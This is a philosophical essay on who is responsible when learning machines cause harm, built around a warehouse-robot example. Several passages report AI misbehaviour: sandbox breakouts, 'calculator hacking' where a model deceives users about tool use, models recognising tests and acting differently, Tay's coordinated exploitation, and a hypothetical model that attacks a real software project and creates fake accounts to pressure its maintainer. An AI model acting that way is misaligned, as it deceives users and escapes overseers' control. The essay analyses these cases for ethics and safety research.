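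Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have defended a view of this kind. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think we can accept machines on similar terms if their failures are as rare as the technology allows and no individual bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. Whether they can depends partly on how well developers can measure their systems' failure rates.

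By 2026, developers were measuring this before release. For example, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's model was less prone to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

OpenAI has forecast how often its models would misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for twenty kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. After the release, the researchers checked the forecasts by measuring the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

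Their forecasts were generally within two to five times the true rate. They got the direction of change right 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, but did worse when the rate changed less. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had looked something up. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and real use, which engineers may be able to reduce.

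This knowledge is too rough for designing a bridge, but it is enough to help decide whether to release a model, so Matthias was wrong to dismiss statistical knowledge altogether. His doubts are more persuasive about rare disasters. As Williams and colleagues concede, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a test of one million, and the worst harms may be this rare. People may also start to use a model in ways that earlier conversations did not cover.

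Another difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested, and a rate measured in tests they recognise may not hold in use. Anthropic's investigators looked inside Mythos 5.2 with tools that partly reveal what a network is representing, something Matthias thought impossible. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they found signs that the model recognised a test and that this influenced something it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether for better or worse. Simulated conversations help because they look less like tests. A separate detector identified nearly all of OpenAI's traditional tests as tests but only about 5% of real conversations, and its rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

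### Machines that stop learning before release

Matthias focuses mostly on machines that learn in use, like version D. Many current AI models are more like version C, because the developer freezes their weights at release. Such a model may still collect information, such as notes on earlier tasks, much as the Mars vehicle stores its images, but its network stays the same until the developer replaces it. Calculator hacking came with a new model, GPT-5.1, rather than developing over months of use, so it presumably resulted from the way OpenAI trained that model.

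When training produces surprising behavior, it does so while the maker still has the machine. The maker of version C can't read its weights to find out how it will take a corner, but could send it past a simulated packing station a million times before selling it. The maker of version D could run the same test, but the robot would soon change and the result might no longer apply. Matthias's claim that nobody can predict the machine is therefore weaker for version C. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have detected calculator hacking before release if OpenAI had run it then. A maker who could have discovered a fault by testing has a weaker excuse than one who could not, though how much testing we can demand depends on what designers owe to the people their machines affect.

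However, a frozen model can behave differently when its surroundings change. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes OpenAI made to its models' instructions may explain some of this. Version C could also start hitting people if the manager moved the packing station, even with no change to its weights.

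### From "nobody is responsible" to "the robot is responsible"

Matthias never concludes that the machine is responsible. He does write that the erroneous behaviour of learning machines "must be attributed to the machine itself", which a hasty reader might take to mean that the machine is to blame. But he is contrasting these errors with those in traditional programs, which are always the programmer's. To reach the stronger conclusion, someone would have to argue by elimination:

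1. No human being is responsible for the harm.
2. Someone or something is responsible for every harm of this kind.
3. The robot is the only candidate left.
4. So the robot is responsible.

Matthias would reject the second premise, since he thinks that some accidents are nobody's responsibility and that society bears the loss. Wanting someone to blame is no evidence that anyone is to blame, though it helps explain why people find the premise attractive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who take the point from Danaher, warn that culpability gaps may strengthen the desire for a scapegoat.

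Matthias's wording may also make the premise seem more plausible than it is. He writes that the designer gradually "transfers" control to the machine, as if any control one party loses must go to another. But when a car's brakes fail, the driver loses control without the car gaining it. He also writes that the programmer of a learning machine transfers part of the control to its operating environment. By the same reasoning, some of the responsibility for the stranded executive would pass to the office tower, or to the passengers whose journeys the lift learned from.

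A defender of robot responsibility could drop the second premise and argue that the robot meets the conditions for being responsible. By Matthias's standard, it would have to know the particular facts surrounding its act and choose freely among suitable alternatives. Being unpredictable is not enough, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. The lift does not know that the executive has a meeting, and version D does not know that ankles break. Some future machine might know such things and base its choices on them. But it would then be responsible for its actions even if its makers were also to blame, so the argument would no longer need a responsibility gap.

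## Why designers may stay responsible for machines that learn

The makers of version D of the warehouse robot could not control its route when it broke the worker's ankle. But months earlier they had freely decided to sell a heavy machine that would keep changing the way it drove. Matthias finds a responsibility gap because he focuses on control over what the machine does in use. Several philosophers and computer scientists focus instead on the earlier decision and conclude that designers stay responsible for machines that learn.

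### Tables that a machine can rewrite

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They used Floridi and Sanders's idea of levels of abstraction to compare the view of a user, who sees only what the agent does, with that of a designer, who also sees the table that controls it.

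We can picture the table as a long list that pairs each situation with a response. One row for the warehouse robot might pair "packing station ahead, nobody near it" with "pass at a distance of 30 centimetres". An unmodifiable table stays as the designer left it. An agent can change parts of a modifiable table and every part of a fully modifiable one. A user may not be able to tell which kind of table an agent has. For example, if version B, the robot with the fixed program, had separate rows for the Christmas rush, a new worker might think in December that it had learned something.

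At the designer's level, an unmodifiable table distinguishes a machine from a human being. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that an agent with such a table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They also conclude that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even if the agent has a fully modifiable table and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

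The table below applies their distinction to the warehouse robots.

| Version | The robot's table during use | Where the entries came from |
|---|---|---|
| B, fixed program | Unmodifiable | Programmers wrote them |
| C, frozen network | Unmodifiable | Training produced them before sale |
| D, learning at work | Modifiable, perhaps fully | Training produced them, and the robot keeps changing them |

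By this test, the makers of version C are as fully responsible as the makers of version B, but for a different reason. B's programmers wrote every row of its table and could have checked it, whereas nobody has ever read C's table. A robot with only ten yes-or-no sensors would need a table of 2^10 = 1,024 rows, which an engineer could read in a day. A robot with a tiny camera of 100 black-or-white pixels would need 2^100 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^30. C's makers could only test a sample of situations before deciding whether to sell the robot. If they are responsible, it is because they sold a machine whose behaviour they knew only from samples. D's makers did the same, so whether the table is fixed matters less to the designer's responsibility than it first seems.

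Whether version D's table is fully modifiable depends on what we count as part of it. The robot can change any of its driving responses, but it can't change its goal of faster deliveries or the procedure that adjusts its weights. A machine that could rewrite those too would be a harder case. Its designers would still have chosen to start it, but parents also choose to have a child, and we don't usually hold them responsible for what she does at forty. Designers must therefore stay responsible for some reason beyond having started the process.

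Grodzinsky and colleagues base designers' responsibility on the care that designers owe to other people. They add that buyers, deployers and the people who train neural networks share the duty to avoid harm. None of these groups, they argue, can use ignorance of what the agent would do as an excuse, because that ignorance, "willful or unintentional, is itself an ethical lapse". This is too strong, since some ignorance is nobody's fault. More plausibly, the lapse is releasing a machine without knowing what it will do. Demir (2012), in *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, summarises the article as saying that a designer's responsibilities increase significantly with artificial agents. On this view, unpredictability gives designers more to do before release, whereas Matthias thinks it excuses them.

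### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn habits of speech from Twitter users. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Peter Lee of Microsoft said that the company had built filters and stress-tested Tay, but that a group of users had worked together to exploit a weakness. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) reply in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that learning software always has such weaknesses, and that the developers should have expected Tay to behave in unforeseen ways even if they did not foresee this attack.

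Miller and colleagues also say that Microsoft could have experimented with volunteers and controlled what they said to Tay. Its staff could have checked Tay's messages before the public saw them, at least on the first day, so that the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. Another company, Candid, was using learning software to sort people's posts on its social network, so the public never read anything the software had written.

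These precautions are stronger evidence that Microsoft was at fault than the general point about unexpected behaviour is. Anyone who had spent time on the internet could have guessed that some people would teach a chatbot to be offensive, and checking its messages for a day would have been cheap. Developers are harder to fault when the harm is difficult to imagine and the precautions are expensive.

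The same three writers had taken a more radical position in 2011. They wanted artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", and they thought the duty to protect the public should restrict self-modifying code and the use of neural networks. Developers instead adopted neural networks, which now run most of the AI systems that people talk about. Society therefore has to decide who is responsible for such machines after their release, as well as whether anyone should build them.

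### The people behind the machine

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, object to Floridi and Sanders for a different reason. They accept that levels of abstraction are useful for some purposes but warn that a level chosen out of context can hide the people behind a computer system. A worker who sees only version D's movements can blame only the robot. If she also knows about the company that set its goal and the manager who put the packing station on a corner, she can question them. Johnson and Miller want us to describe computer systems in ways that keep them "tethered" to the humans who create and deploy them.

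The word "autonomous" can also hide the people a machine depends on. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), by Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman in Technology and Society, gives the example of drones that people call autonomous because they can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by themselves. Such a drone may still need an operator to watch it and understand what it is doing in abnormal conditions. Another example is a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to connect patients with distant doctors. Engineers had to test it, the hospital has to train the people who run and maintain it, and the buyers had to make sure it would not disrupt the hospital's other procedures.

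This is a good reason to investigate the people first, but it doesn't show that the machine is not a moral agent, because calling it one could be dangerous and still correct. Johnson and Miller treat the debate as a struggle over what computer systems should mean to us, not as an attempt to discover the systems' true status.

### Two separate decisions

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, responds to both Matthias and the philosopher Robert Sparrow on the responsibility gap. Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what it does, whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself.

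Johnson thinks that Matthias and Sparrow both treat technology as if it developed by a logic of its own. Research on the history and sociology of technology suggests instead that engineers, funders, regulators and the public pull it in different directions, and that it could have turned out differently. As an example, she cites a 2012 report from the US Department of Defense that put less emphasis on making robots autonomous and more on having them support human decisions. Her criticism applies well to Matthias, who says that society will not give up learning machines, but less well to Sparrow, who concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical. That conclusion would have little point if armies had no choice about using them.

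Johnson's main point is that a responsibility gap would require two decisions. People would have to create and release machines that nobody can understand or control, and also accept that nobody has to answer for them. They can do the first without the second. A city could allow lifts that learn and still require the manufacturer to explain why one stranded a passenger.

Johnson means accountability in roughly Nissenbaum's sense, which is very different from Floridi's. She takes her definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Someone who is accountable must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or the public, which can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences. Johnson accepts that people might one day settle for having nobody accountable. She thinks they have good reason not to, because accountability keeps developers under pressure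 to make their machines safe.

Matthias could reply that he doubted the justice of making somebody answer for the machine, not society's ability to do so. A village that made its oldest inhabitant answer for every bad harvest would have no responsibility gap, but the practice would be unfair. Johnson shows that no technology forces people to stop holding one another responsible, but she still needs a reason why designers are fairer targets than the oldest inhabitant. Michael Nagenborg and his colleagues, whom she discusses, argue that engineers who avoided responsibility for a dangerous product would seriously breach their professional duties. A more general reason is that the designers decided to release the machine.

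### Rules for computing artifacts

Keith Miller led an attempt to put this kind of responsibility into writing. The work began in March 2010, and more than 50 people from nine countries had signed the result by the time of Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*. The version they discuss has five rules, which say roughly the following:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use it.
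2. Nobody's responsibility shrinks merely because more people become involved.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
4. Everyone involved must make a reasonable effort to consider the wider system of people and institutions in which the artifact will work.
5. Nobody who makes, promotes or evaluates an artifact may deceive its users about it or its foreseeable effects.

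The second rule explains how a designer can be fully responsible while buyers and trainers are responsible too. Under this rule, people are responsible for an artifact's effects only as far as they could reasonably have foreseen them. All three people who wrote the 2008 article signed the rules, which are milder than their earlier claim that even unintentional ignorance is a lapse.

### The argument from the decision to release

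These writers differ in emphasis, but the argument they have in common goes roughly like this:

1. Building or releasing a machine is an act that people control, even if they can't control what the machine does afterwards.
2. People who release a learning machine can foresee that it may do harm, even if they can't foresee exactly what it will do.
3. Someone who freely takes a foreseeable risk is responsible for the harm that comes of it.
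4. So the people who release a learning machine are responsible for the harm it does.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "tracing". Their usual example is a driver who is too drunk to brake in time. He has lost control by the time he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he was going to drive.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a company, though a junior engineer may have had little say. The second depends on how much the makers have to foresee. Knowing that something unexpected may happen is not enough, because that is true of every product and every child. But version D's makers knew that a heavy machine would try out new routes near people and that its training rewarded speed, so they could easily have foreseen a collision.

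Suppose version D learns to drive at a speed that makes its motor hum, and the hum gives one worker a seizure because she has a condition no doctor has described. The makers could not have foreseen this, and the argument gives us no reason to blame them. But version B might have hummed in the same way, so the makers' excuse does not depend on the machine's learning.

A real case from the early internet is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself from computer to computer, which spread much faster than he expected. Worms were new at the time, and the computer ethicist Batya Friedman asks whether he was really negligent. He knew that the program would copy itself, which seems enough to make him responsible for some of the trouble, though perhaps not for its scale. No programmer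 could now claim that a worm's rapid spread was unforeseeable. Accidents with learning machines similarly make later ones easier to foresee.

Under the second of Miller's rules, when many people contribute to a machine, none of them can escape responsibility by pointing to the others. This doesn't mean that any of them did wrong. Johnson suggests asking all of them about their own part, for example whether the design was adequate, whether the instructions were clear and whether the users followed them. They may all have good answers, in which case they would have accounted for the accident without anyone being to blame.

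A long chain of users creates a different problem. Suppose the maker of version C publishes its network with only warehouses in mind, another company retrains it for hospitals, and one hospital uses the resulting robot to carry hot soup through a children's ward. According to Grodzinsky and colleagues, someone who wants to use an artifact for a new purpose ought to ask its creator first. They find it ironic that most software developers disclaim all warranties even for the intended purpose. In this example the retrainer and the hospital made the most important decisions, so the argument applies mainly to them. It also applies somewhat to the first maker, since a company that publishes a network can expect strangers to adapt it.

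The third premise is the weakest. Imagine two companies that sell identical robots after equally careless testing. One robot breaks a worker's ankle, and the other, by luck, never hits anyone. Both companies made the same bad decision with the same knowledge, so the first two premises support blaming them equally for taking the risk. To blame the first company for the ankle as well, we have to accept that luck can affect what people deserve blame for. Philosophers call this moral luck and disagree about whether it exists. Most people do blame a drunk driver more if he kills someone than if he gets home safely.

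The third premise also leaves out whether the risk was worth taking. If collisions were rare enough and the makers warned their customers, selling version D might have been the right decision, and a worker could still be hurt. The makers should then explain what happened, compensate her and try to improve the robot, but it would be odd to blame them for making the right decision. The argument therefore makes Matthias's gap much smaller but does not close it, because some harms will still come from reasonable risks, as they do with careful driving and medicines that have rare side effects.

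### Recent law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, adopts much of this argument. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

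A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence is not available if the defect is due to software still within the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can update. If version D's maker can still update the robot, it can't avoid liability by proving that the robot learned to cut the corner after it arrived in the customer's warehouse.

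Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. This test is stricter than Miller's second rule, which depends on what a particular person could reasonably have foreseen.

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies can settle their shares among themselves. Compensation is a fixed sum, so one company pays less if another pays more, but blaming one company more does not have to mean blaming another less. Liability under the directive is also strict, so a company that took a reasonable risk may still have to pay.

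Lawmakers could also write a rule specifically for AI developers that makes them liable for harm their models cause to third parties, even if nobody intended it.

Courts might not have to decide what the model meant to do, either. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind. Courts infer intent, and sometimes attribute it by a legal fiction, to allocate blame and manage risk. If Gervais and Nay are right, a court could treat a model's conduct as intentional for some legal purpose and still make the developer pay.

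### A test that reaches a real project

The argument also applies to accidents before a machine is in ordinary use. Suppose a government institute is testing how well a company's AI model can attack computer systems. During the test, the model submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. By luck, nobody is harmed.

Johnson and Miller would want to know what the people did, even if it would be natural to call the model dishonest. The company trained a model that would behave this way and made it available. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Testers can have a good reason to turn safeguards off, since they may want to see what a model would do without them, but that makes it more important to keep the model away from real targets. People also decided how closely to monitor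 the test and how quickly they could stop it.

The testers can be responsible for taking the risk without having foreseen the fake accounts, because a model with its cyber safeguards off and an internet connection might attack something real. They could have told the model to leave real people alone, but a model can ignore a warning, whereas cutting the connection would have worked whatever the model tried to do. If the institute repeated the test safely with such a warning and the model attacked just as often, anyone who later ran a similar test would have less of an excuse for relying on a warning.

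Since nobody is harmed in this example, any blame is for taking the risk. The maintainer never agreed to take part in the test. Miller and colleagues make the same point about the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the man using the autopilot had chosen to try it but the truck driver had not. They propose that a board like a university's ethics board should review learning software before its public release. Such a board would probably approve of the test's purpose, because finding dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone is part of the care designers owe. It would also ask why the test needed an internet connection.

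## The objection that a robot only follows rules others gave it

The case for holding designers responsible rests on what people did before the accident. A much older objection is that a robot does only what somebody's rules make it do, however surprising its behaviour, so none of its acts are really its own.

People usually trace this objection to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She wanted to discourage exaggerated ideas about the engine and was not writing about blame. But if a machine originates nothing, it seems to follow that it does not originate any wrong it does.

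Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in his 1950 essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He argued that people cannot be sure their own original work isn't just the growth of a seed that teaching planted in them. He also proposed that engineers could build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments. He saw that this might sound paradoxical, because if a machine's rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it, learning should not be able to change them. His answer was that some of the rules never change, while those that learning alters are valid only for a time. He compared this to the US Constitution, under which ordinary laws are passed and repealed.

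Version D of the warehouse robot has rules of both kinds. The procedure that adjusts its weights stays as the engineers wrote it, but the weights change from day to day. When the robot cuts the corner, it follows a rule that nobody gave it or would have known how to give it. This answers Lovelace's remark as she worded it. Her defender can still argue that the engineers wrote the procedure, so whatever it produces is theirs too.

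### PERI and the globe

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argues that no robot will ever be a moral agent, and he illustrated his argument with PERI, a robot in his laboratory. As Sullins describes the experiment, PERI either holds on to a globe, which represents a good act, or drops it, which represents a bad one. PERI does whichever its program, written by people, tells it to do.

Bringsjord concedes that PERI could surprise its programmers if they added a random factor, such as having it draw a number from 1 to 100 and drop the globe whenever the number is above 90. But PERI would not be choosing what to do, any more than a die chooses to land on six. Either the program or chance determines what PERI does, and PERI does not choose freely in either case.

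Sullins replies that upbringing is a kind of programming too. People's beliefs, goals and desires come from culture, education and brain chemistry, so if Bringsjord's argument rules out PERI as a moral agent, it rules out everyone. Sullins concludes that the kind of free will Bringsjord demands is a "red herring" in discussions of moral agency.

This shows that the test is too strict, but not that robots are moral agents. If someone says that Anna can't be a competent driver because she sometimes makes mistakes, we can answer that all drivers do, but Anna still has to take her driving test. There may be some other requirement for moral agency that people meet and PERI does not.

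A parent who teaches a child not to break things usually explains why, and the child can later see that it is right to break a window to reach someone in a fire. But nobody can give PERI a reason to hold the globe. The experimenters decided that dropping it would count as bad, and PERI would have behaved the same way if they had decided the opposite.

Bringsjord could say that people have a power to choose that is neither determined nor random. Some philosophers believe this, but they have found it difficult to explain what the power is, and Bringsjord would also have to show that no robot could have it. He regards a robot's program as an obstacle to freedom, but Sullins mentions a writer, Joseph Emile Nadeau, who thought a program could make freedom possible. Nadeau held that an act is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only a strictly logical reasoning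 program could do this. On his view, people are not free, and a robot running such a program would be the first moral agent on Earth.

### Tracing the rules back

Bringsjord's objection also applies to people, because it is about whether anything determines an act. A more careful version is about who supplied the rules. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, uses this version as a test to rule machines out. For Hew, a moral agent is one that deserves praise or blame for what it does.

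The test identifies everything that supplied a system, S, with its rules, then everything that supplied those suppliers with theirs, and so on. Each path back is a chain. If every chain reaches, in a finite number of steps, a human being outside the systems already in that chain, then S is not a moral agent. Hew adds that the people at the ends of the chains hold all the responsibility for S. If even one chain never ends this way, S might be a moral agent, but the test doesn't show that it is.

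A mousetrap follows the rule "if the pressure on the trigger passes a certain level, spring shut". Its designer, its manufacturer and the person who set it supplied that rule, so tracing the rule back leads to people in one step. Hew thinks that anyone who calls a mousetrap a moral agent must say the same of every device that senses and acts, even the valve that refills a toilet tank.

Tracing the behaviour of MENACE, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, back to people takes one more step than it does for a machine with fixed rules. The beads in its matchboxes set the odds of each move, and a procedure Michie devised changes those odds by adding and removing beads. Its opponents also affect the beads, but they are people or programs that people wrote.

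Version D's chains are similar, since its weights came from a learning procedure that engineers supplied. Hew treats a learning machine as two machines, one that acts and one that rewrites the first machine's rules. The second never changes, so the rules still trace back to a human being. The same is true of programs that modify their own code, since in Hew's examples the part that does the modifying stays fixed. In evolutionary computing, people specify how candidate programs multiply and which ones survive. Hew thinks a neural network might escape the test if its units set one another's rules, but not if people trained it, which excludes version C.

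The verdict on version D depends on what counts as supplying a rule. Suppose the robot learns to brake early on one stretch of floor because condensation makes it slippery. No person supplied that. Hew would presumably say that the robot got information from the wet floor, not rules. But in a neural network, what the robot learns about the floor is stored in the same weights as everything else that controls its driving, so the distinction is hard to draw.

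### The exemption for adults

People get many of their rules from parents and teachers. If every chain of rule suppliers behind a person ended with other people, she would not be a moral agent either. Hew avoids this by proposing that an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules. One of her chains then keeps leading back to her, without ever reaching anyone else.

Hew gives no independent reason for this exemption. Most people regard such an adult as a moral agent, and the exemption brings the test into line with that judgment. Checking a definition against common judgments is sensible, but it can't show that people differ from machines here, because Hew has already assumed the difference. Later in the article, Hew warns against setting a condition that requires a human being and then concluding that only human beings can meet it.

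One could argue that humans are exempt because they can give themselves rules. Anna, for example, notices that she interrupts people, decides that this is rude and trains herself to stop. But Hew's treatment of version D suggests an objection. If we split Anna into a part that acts and a part that changes how she acts, the second part includes the way her brain cells strengthen their connections, which she can't alter. If a fixed learning procedure disqualifies the robot, it is hard to see why Anna's doesn't disqualify her.

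The best answer is that Anna judged her habit and could also judge the standard she used. She might decide that in her family interrupting is a sign of interest. Version D never evaluates its goal of faster deliveries in this way. This is a real difference, but it is about what Anna and the robot can do with their rules, not who supplied them.

The test also gives odd results for animals. It excludes every robot that could hold a conversation about ethics but not a wolf, because no person gave the wolf most of its rules. Hew can accept this, since passing the test isn't enough to make something a moral agent. But then a creature can be free of human rules without governing itself in any sense that matters to morality.

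### Many generations of machines

Hew uses another mousetrap to argue that a person who builds a machine that builds a machine, and so on for thousands of generations, remains responsible for what the last one makes. Suppose the last machine makes an ordinary mousetrap, and each earlier machine only assembled the next from parts by a fixed method. The mousetrap deserves no more praise or blame than any other mousetrap, and the simple machines that led up to it deserve none either. Hew concludes that the people who started the series are still fully responsible for the mousetrap.

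That last step assumes that somebody must always hold all the responsibility, but as we have seen, some harms may be nobody's fault. Still, the example shows that a long series of machines does not by itself excuse the person who started it. Someone who pushes the first of a thousand dominoes, knowing that the last will knock over a candle, is as much to blame for the fire as if there had been only two dominoes.

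The question is harder when nobody knows what the last machine will make. Hew imagines that we switch on what seems to be a single machine, and it builds something unpredictable. Hew thinks we are responsible for the product because we chose to use the machine. Then we discover that the casing hid a series of machines, each building the next. If responsibility dwindled with each generation, this discovery would excuse us, even though we had done the same thing. Hew admits that this result is unsatisfactory rather than contradictory.

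A defender of dwindling responsibility can agree that the number of machines doesn't matter and say that foresight does. A builder can usually predict less about the thousandth generation than about the second. If foresight is what matters, finding the hidden machines doesn't change how responsible we are, because we couldn't predict the product before we found them either. Similarly, we hold parents less responsible for their great-grandchildren's conduct than for their children's, but not because we count the generations.

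Hew allowed one case in which a machine's rules would not trace back to people. A later machine in the series might rewrite an earlier one until its rules bore no resemblance to those its human makers gave it. The rewritten machine would then supply rules to others, including the machine that rewrote it, so tracing the rules back would lead round in a loop. In a 1947 lecture, Turing had already imagined a machine that altered its instructions out of all recognition. Hew considered such loops possible but beyond any technology foreseeable in 2014.

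### AI systems that write code for later ones

AI systems now write much of the code that companies use to build later AI systems. Suppose the maker of version D has an AI system write the training program for its next warehouse robot, and an engineer approves the program after a quick look. The new robot's rules came from the training program, but people built the AI system that wrote it. Even if an earlier AI system helped to build that one, people built the first. People also supplied rules directly, since someone chose the robot's goal. So by Hew's test, the new robot is not a moral agent.

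The people at the ends of the chains may have decided very little. An AI system learns to write code partly from programs that many people wrote. These people are outside the system and supplied some of its rules, so by Hew's procedure a student who once posted a sorting program online is among the people responsible for the warehouse robot. Hew treats the division of responsibility as a separate question and could give the student a share of zero. But then we need another way to identify the responsible people, such as asking who decided to use the robot near workers.

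The engineer who approved the program had more influence than the student, and perhaps less than he should have had. In *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products*, Douglas and colleagues (2021) worry that when a computer makes some of the design decisions in an engineering project, designers may come to believe they are not wholly responsible for the product. The engineer in our example could truthfully say that he did not write the faulty line, but he approved a program he had barely read and can be held responsible for that.

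It is harder to say whether current practice produces a loop. Suppose an AI system rewrites the program that will train its next version. If the two versions are different systems, the chain leads back through earlier versions to people. If they are one system that changes over time, that system now helps supply its own rules, as Hew says an adult does.

We face the same choice with Anna. Many of the rules she has at forty came from herself at thirty, who got many from herself at twenty, and so on back to a baby who chose none. Her chain is endless only if we count all these stages as one Anna. We naturally do, because she remembers her earlier life and accepts her past actions as her own. Hew would need to explain why successive versions of an AI system are, or are not, connected in a similar way.

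Loops are also too easy to make. A programmer can write two short programs that occasionally change a line in each other. Neither is anywhere near being a moral agent, but the chain of suppliers for each program's rules passes back and forth between the two forever, so the test as stated no longer excludes them. Hew leaves open how large the changes must be and advises ethicists to look for machines that erase the rules they started with. A program that overwrote itself with random numbers would do that too. To exclude it, we would have to ask whether the new rules were better supported by reasons than the old ones, and we can't learn that by tracing who or what supplied them.

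### Design as manipulation

Hakli and Mäkelä give a different reason for thinking that the source of a robot's rules matters. Critics of robot responsibility often name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and roboticists reply that they will add it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume a robot that has every capacity anyone has demanded. They object that it has these capacities because engineers put them there, which further engineering can't change.

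They also avoid the mistake Sullins found in Bringsjord's argument. They accept that genes and upbringing may determine what people do, but hold that it matters what kind of process shaped the agent. So they compare robots with Beth, the philosopher who got her colleague Ann's values through brainwashing.

Alfred Mele, who invented the Beth example, says the problem with such values is that they are compelled. A value is compelled if the agent can't get rid of it, can't bring about conditions that would let her do so, and did not arrange this herself. Unlike Beth, who had other values before she was brainwashed, a new robot has no earlier values. Mele also covers this case by imagining a devil who creates someone with fixed values from the start. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like the devil's creature because, whatever else robots learn, they can't shed the goal that makes them learn.

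In a later article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä extend the conclusion to teams of people and machines. Some philosophers had suggested that a robot could be partly responsible for what such a team does. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either. Popa similarly argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but can't be morally responsible because they depend on human goals built into their design.

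Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. This weakens their case, because people's inborn wish to avoid pain then seems to count as compelled too. They could instead say that compulsion undermines responsibility only when another agent causes it, but then they would have to explain why the source matters.

### Ernie, Bernie and the goddess

Mele's most useful case for thinking about robots resembles design more than brainwashing. The goddess Diana knows the laws of nature and the state of her universe, which together determine everything that will happen. She creates a fertilised egg in a woman called Mary so that the child, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his parents conceived him in the ordinary way. Many people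 think Ernie is less responsible for the act than Bernie, or not responsible at all.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes how philosophers use manipulation cases to argue that nobody is responsible if the past determines everything. If Ernie isn't responsible, and there is no relevant difference between him and Bernie, then Bernie isn't responsible either. Those who reject this conclusion can give a "hard-line" reply, that Ernie is responsible after all, or a "soft-line" reply, that he isn't but something about his history distinguishes him from Bernie.

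Hakli and Mäkelä need a soft-line reply about robots, but Mele, whose theory they rely on, does not give one about Ernie. Gudmunsen points out in *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) that Mele thinks anyone who believes responsibility is compatible with determinism should regard Ernie as free and responsible. Beth's brainwashers overrode the values she had, but Diana overrode nothing when she created Ernie, and a robot's makers don't override anything either.

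Gudmunsen tries to supply the missing difference by proposing that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the "causal source" of what it does. He takes the notion of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. Roughly, it is the cause that an act depends on most reliably across a range of circumstances. Bernie's acts depend mostly on his own decisions, which in turn depend on evolution and chance, and these are not agents. Ernie's acts depend mostly on what Diana did, and she is an agent.

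By this standard, the makers of version D are probably the source of its habit of hurrying. If they had rewarded gentle handling of the shelves, version D would have learned to be gentle in almost any warehouse. They are less clearly the source of the shortcut past the packing station, since the same reward in a different building would have produced a different shortcut or none. Gudmunsen holds that designers are usually the source of what their products do, because in other circumstances they would have changed the design to get the same result. For example, people designing a golf ball for use on the Moon would make it from a heavier material. But version D's makers would not have changed anything to preserve a shortcut they didn't know about.

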